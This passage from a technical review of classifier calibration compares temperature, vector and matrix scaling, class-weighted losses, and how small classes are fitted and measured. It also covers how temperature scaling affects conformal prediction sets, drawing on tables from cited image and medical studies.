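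There is also a theoretical reason to use more than one temperature. Berta and colleagues show that if the inputs of each class are normally distributed and the classifier is linear, the correct calibrator is in general quadratic in the logits. Matrix scaling is enough if all the classes have the same spread.

The comparison covered 1,365 experiments, combining seven models with three splits of each of 65 tabular datasets. The table shows average changes on the test data, and negative changes are improvements.

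| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling with penalties | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Matrix scaling without penalties worsened log loss on almost half of the datasets. In a test that counted each dataset once, only structured matrix scaling had significantly better log loss than every other method.

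On images, structured matrix scaling was usually only slightly better than a single temperature. For eight modern networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it lowered the log loss by a further 0.002 to 0.027. Only LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, gained much, with further reductions of 0.057 and 0.139. These are averages over all classes, so they do not show how much any single class gained.

### Balancing the losses of the classes

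Another approach keeps the calibrator and changes the loss. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration*, add up the log loss separately for the cases that truly belong to each class. They standardise these class losses $L_k$ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. From the standardised loss $\bar L_k$ they compute a weight, and then minimise the weighted total:

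$$w_k = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{-\bar L_k/\alpha}} - \frac{\beta}{2}, \qquad \text{total loss} = \sum_k (1+w_k)\,L_k .$$

The method gives more weight to classes with a higher loss. It tunes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ automatically, starting from $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1.5$, and can be combined with several calibrators. With temperature scaling, it cannot change the predicted class because it only changes the value of the single temperature.

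Equal class losses are a questionable aim, because even the cohort's exact probabilities give an average log loss of 0.858 for ill patients and 0.134 for healthy ones. The formula also sums losses without dividing by class size, so healthy patients have the higher total in the uncalibrated cohort (203 against 104) only because there are 810 of them. With the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, healthy patients get a weight of 1.35 and ill patients 0.65. The fitted confidence rises from 0.910 to 0.923, and the gap for positive predictions grows from 0.160 to 0.173.

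Jung and colleagues nevertheless report that, with temperature scaling, balancing lowered the ECE for all ten networks on standard image datasets, by between 0.03 and 0.63 percentage points. It lowered the ECE much more on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, for example from 6.84% to 2.53% and from 8.89% to 4.44%. The test sets for those versions have 10,000 images, the same number as the standard test sets, in which every class is equally common, so they may be balanced too. If the calibration images kept the unequal mixture, the ordinary fit would have used a different class mixture from the test set's, and another temperature could easily do better. The gain would then come from that mismatch, and it might vanish where the two sets match.

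### Fitting a small class

The standard error of a rate $p$ estimated from $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is 0.031 for all 200 of the cohort's positive predictions and 0.097 for the roughly 20 in a calibration set of 100 patients.

This noise can change treatment. Under the earlier rule, a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds 0.8. In 23% of calibration sets with 20 positive predictions, at least 17 would be correct. The fitted probability would then be at least 0.85, and the hospital would wrongly treat everyone with a positive prediction. With 200 positive predictions, the hospital would make this mistake in about 4% of sets.

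A noisy separate fit can still be better than a shared one. If a shared temperature leaves a gap of $d$ in a class, its squared error there is about $d^2$. A separate fit has no such systematic gap, but its average squared error from noise is $p(1-p)/n$. The separate fit is better on average when

$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

For the cohort's positive predictions, $d$ is 0.160, so eight cases are enough. If the shared temperature left a gap of only 0.03, the hospital would need more than 200 cases. Eight cases are risky even when $d$ is 0.160, because all eight predictions would be right in one calibration set out of ten, and the fitted confidence would then be 1.

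Experiments on medical images show the same dependence on sample size. In *Calibration of Medical Imaging Classification Systems with Weight Scaling*, Frenkel and Goldberger tested three networks on each of three datasets. The cells give the ECE in percent for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

| | Chest X-rays, 15 classes | Skin lesions, 7 classes | COVID-19 X-rays, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
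| Calibration images | 11,212 | 1,001 | 112 |
| Uncalibrated | 2.1 / 4.2 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 4.9 / 7.7 | 6.1 / 6.3 / 8.9 |
| One temperature | 2.1 / 4.2 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.4 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 6.6 / 6.8 |
| Vector scaling | 2.0 / 3.0 / 1.8 | 5.3 / 7.6 / 3.6 | 21.4 / 29.7 / 9.3 |
| Matrix scaling | 3.7 / 3.5 / 4.7 | 3.1 / 3.3 / 1.8 | 15.4 / 20.8 / 8.3 |

Vector scaling beat a single temperature for every network with 11,212 calibration images and lost to it for every network with 1,001 or 112. Overfitting probably does not fully explain the worst results, because vector scaling has only six parameters for three classes, and matrix scaling, which has twelve, did better on the COVID-19 images. A failure to converge during fitting could produce this pattern. Berta and colleagues found such a failure in the original code for temperature scaling, and its developers have since fixed it.

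Pooling small classes is a compromise between using one temperature for all classes and using one for each. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, let classes with similar numbers of predictions share a temperature. They choose its value so that the expected number of correct predictions in the pooled classes equals the actual number. Overconfidence in one class can still cancel underconfidence in another class in the same pool, so pooling works best when the classes are miscalibrated in the same direction. Yun and colleagues use half of the calibration set to train the network that chooses between their temperatures and the other half to fit the final temperatures. Otherwise, the same noise could affect both the groups and their temperatures.

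### Measuring a small class

Even after a perfect correction, a small class will usually look miscalibrated. Suppose a bin holds $n$ cases whose stated probability $p$ is exactly right. The observed frequency $\hat p$ still varies around $p$, roughly as a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The average size of a normal deviation, ignoring its sign, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore

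$$E\,|\hat p - p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}},$$

which for $p=0.75$ is 0.077 with 20 cases and 0.024 with 200.

This bias distorts comparisons between classes of unequal size. In a test set of 100 patients from the cohort, perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an expected gap of 0.077 for the 20 positive predictions and 0.019 for the 80 negative ones. A reader could conclude that calibration is four times worse for the smaller class, although neither class is miscalibrated. Using more bins increases the bias. If 200 cases are split evenly into ten bins of 20 and $p$ is close to 0.75 in every bin, the expected error is again about 0.077.

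The bias also makes real improvements look smaller. With 20 cases, the measured gap averages about 0.115 when the true gap is 0.10, and 0.077 when the true gap is zero. A calibrator that removed the whole gap would therefore seem to have removed only about a third of it.

An analyst can correct for this by working with squared gaps. If the stated probability is $c$, the quantity

$$(\hat p - c)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

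equals the true squared gap on average, for any $n$ above 1. It can be negative in a single sample, which is a sign that noise could explain the whole gap. The artificial labels that Kull and colleagues drew from the stated probabilities serve the same purpose and work for any measure, including the ECE.

If 15 of 20 positive predictions are right, a standard 95% interval for the real rate (Wilson's) runs from 0.53 to 0.89. This includes both the exact probability of 0.75 and, narrowly, the uncalibrated 0.881, so the sample is too small to show whether the original model was wrong. If 150 of 200 are right, the interval runs from 0.69 to 0.80 and excludes 0.881. The gap between the two Venn-ABERS probabilities is far too narrow to serve as such an interval.

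These formulas assume independent cases. If 200 images come from 20 patients, ten each, and the model is either right on all of a patient's images or wrong on all of them, the effective sample size is only 20, and the standard error is 0.097, not 0.031. With $m$ images per patient and a correlation $r$ between outcomes from the same patient, the variance is multiplied by $1+(m-1)r$. At $r=0.5$, the effective sample size is about 36.

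Analysts can allow for this without knowing $r$ by resampling patients. They draw patients at random with replacement, keep all the images of each patient drawn, and recompute the gap. They repeat this many times and take the interval from the spread of the results. To include the noise in the calibrator, they also have to redraw the calibration patients and refit the calibrator each time. Resampling the signed gap is better than resampling its absolute value, which is never negative and carries the bias into every resample. In CalArena, Berta and colleagues similarly redraw whole datasets for three of the benchmarks, because results for several models on one dataset are not independent.

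### Tests of separate temperatures

*Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) tests classifiers of malignant and benign cases and reports the ECE separately for predicted probabilities of malignancy below and above 0.5, that is, for each predicted class. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE in both ranges for both networks tested. In one network, an alternative temperature then lowered the ECE for benign predictions from 0.0080 to 0.0058 but raised it for malignant predictions from 0.0135 to 0.0287. Using a separate temperature for each predicted class would avoid this trade-off.

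Frenkel and Goldberger (2021), in *Network Calibration by Class-based Temperature Scaling*, found that calibration error differs between classes and proposed a temperature for each one. They report that accuracy stayed the same in almost all cases. Since it sometimes changed, their method probably applies each temperature to its own class's logit, because choosing one temperature by predicted class would leave accuracy unchanged.

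Jung and colleagues compared this method with ordinary temperature scaling. On standard datasets it had the higher ECE for nine of ten networks, though the differences were at most 0.31 percentage points. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 it had the lower ECE for three of four networks, but on imbalanced CIFAR-100 it had the higher ECE for three of four, for example 11.54% against 8.89%. The 9,787 calibration images for imbalanced CIFAR-100 cover 100 classes, so the rare classes must have had very few images each. Because the ECE pools all classes, these results do not show whether the errors within single classes shrank.

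Li and colleagues designed their separate temperatures to help estimate a model's accuracy from its average confidence. This is useful when, for example, a hospital receives a model trained elsewhere and has no labels to test it with, as is often the case. Networks trained on classes of unequal size tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. A single temperature that lowers all confidences makes the rare-class predictions even more underconfident.

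The 2022 study trained networks on one source and tested the estimates on images that were artificially altered or came from other hospitals. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points. For the scans, the networks mark a region pixel by pixel, and the study estimates the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the marked and true regions.

| | One temperature | One per predicted class | Vector scaling |
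|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal CIFAR-10, altered images | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| Skin lesions, altered images | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Skin lesions, other hospitals | 12.1 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Brain lesions, altered scans | 9.7 | 1.6 | 11.4 |
| Prostate, altered scans | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Prostate, other hospitals | 9.2 | 7.8 | 11.2 |

The differences between the first two columns are not significant in the first three rows and are significant at the 1% level in the last three. Noise may explain the small gain on skin lesions, because the rarest class has 115 images, of which only about 35 would be in the calibration set. The large gains on scans may also come partly from the choice of fitting target. The separate temperatures for lesions and prostates were fitted to the Dice score, which is the quantity the study measured, whereas the single temperature was fitted to accuracy.

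The abstract reports an 18% improvement in accuracy estimates for skin lesions from other hospitals. That figure matches the result for a different technique, which counts the predictions above a confidence threshold. Its error fell from 7.1 to 5.8, but the difference was not significant in the study's own test. The temperature method improved by less than 2%.

The 2026 study extended the comparison to 197 changed test sets for three classification tasks. Using a separate temperature for each class lowered the average error from 7.33 to 7.06 (p = 0.02). Most of the sets are altered copies of the same CIFAR images, so they are not independent and the p-value is probably too small. The benefit was clearer when class proportions changed. On test data with only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, class-specific versions of the methods reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

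The method proposed in Frenkel and Goldberger's medical study adjusts confidence by an amount that depends on the original confidence, regardless of class. On chest X-rays and skin lesions, it brought mean confidence closer to accuracy for most classes, but it widened the gap for a few by lowering their confidence.

### Temperature scaling and sets of labels

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It scores how poorly each label fits a case, then sets a threshold so that about 90% of the true labels in held-out data score at or below it. For a new case, it returns every label that scores within the threshold. The 90% rate holds on average over all cases, and the rate for a single class can be much lower.

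*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* tests how temperature scaling affects three conformal prediction methods. LAC scores a label as one minus its probability. APS sorts the labels by probability and adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the one being scored. RAPS does the same but adds a penalty for labels far down the list.

The study tested six network-dataset pairs and repeated each experiment 100 times with random splits. It measured coverage within each true class, which is the share of cases in that class whose prediction sets included the class. Coverage, unlike confidence, is a meaningful target within each true class. The table shows the results for a residual network on CIFAR-100, with a fitted temperature of 1.52. "Worst classes" is the average distance of coverage from 90%, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes furthest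 from it.

| | Labels per set, before and after scaling | Worst classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LAC | 1.62 / 1.57 | 13.9 / 12.9 |
| APS | 5.31 / 9.14 | 12.6 / 9.0 |
| RAPS | 2.88 / 4.96 | 11.7 / 7.9 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90%. For APS and RAPS, coverage of the worst classes improved and the prediction sets grew in all six combinations. LAC hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, where the networks are right about 95% of the time, the sets grew only slightly.

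An example with four classes shows why the sets grow. Suppose the APS threshold comes from a hard case with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.06, whose true label is the third most probable. The threshold is then $0.50+0.30+0.14=0.94$. An easy case with probabilities 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 needs only one label to reach it. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.87, but the top probability of the easy case falls much further, to 0.72. Adding the second label brings the total to 0.85, so the set needs a third. The study proves that the threshold falls as the temperature rises above 1, and argues that the probabilities of typical cases fall by more.

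The measurement bias makes the gain in class coverage partly uncertain. The usual ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, and about 40 would remain after the study removed those for calibration. If true coverage were exactly 90% in every class, the observed rates would still have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the 5% of classes furthest from 90% would be off by about 11 points on average. For a residual network on ImageNet, the reported distance for APS fell from 16.0 to 13.8 points. Much of both figures may therefore be noise, though the drop is consistent across networks.

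The study recommends fitting two temperatures. One calibrates the probabilities that users see, and the other is used only to build the prediction sets. The developer can then choose between smaller sets and more even coverage of the classes without making the stated probabilities less reliable.
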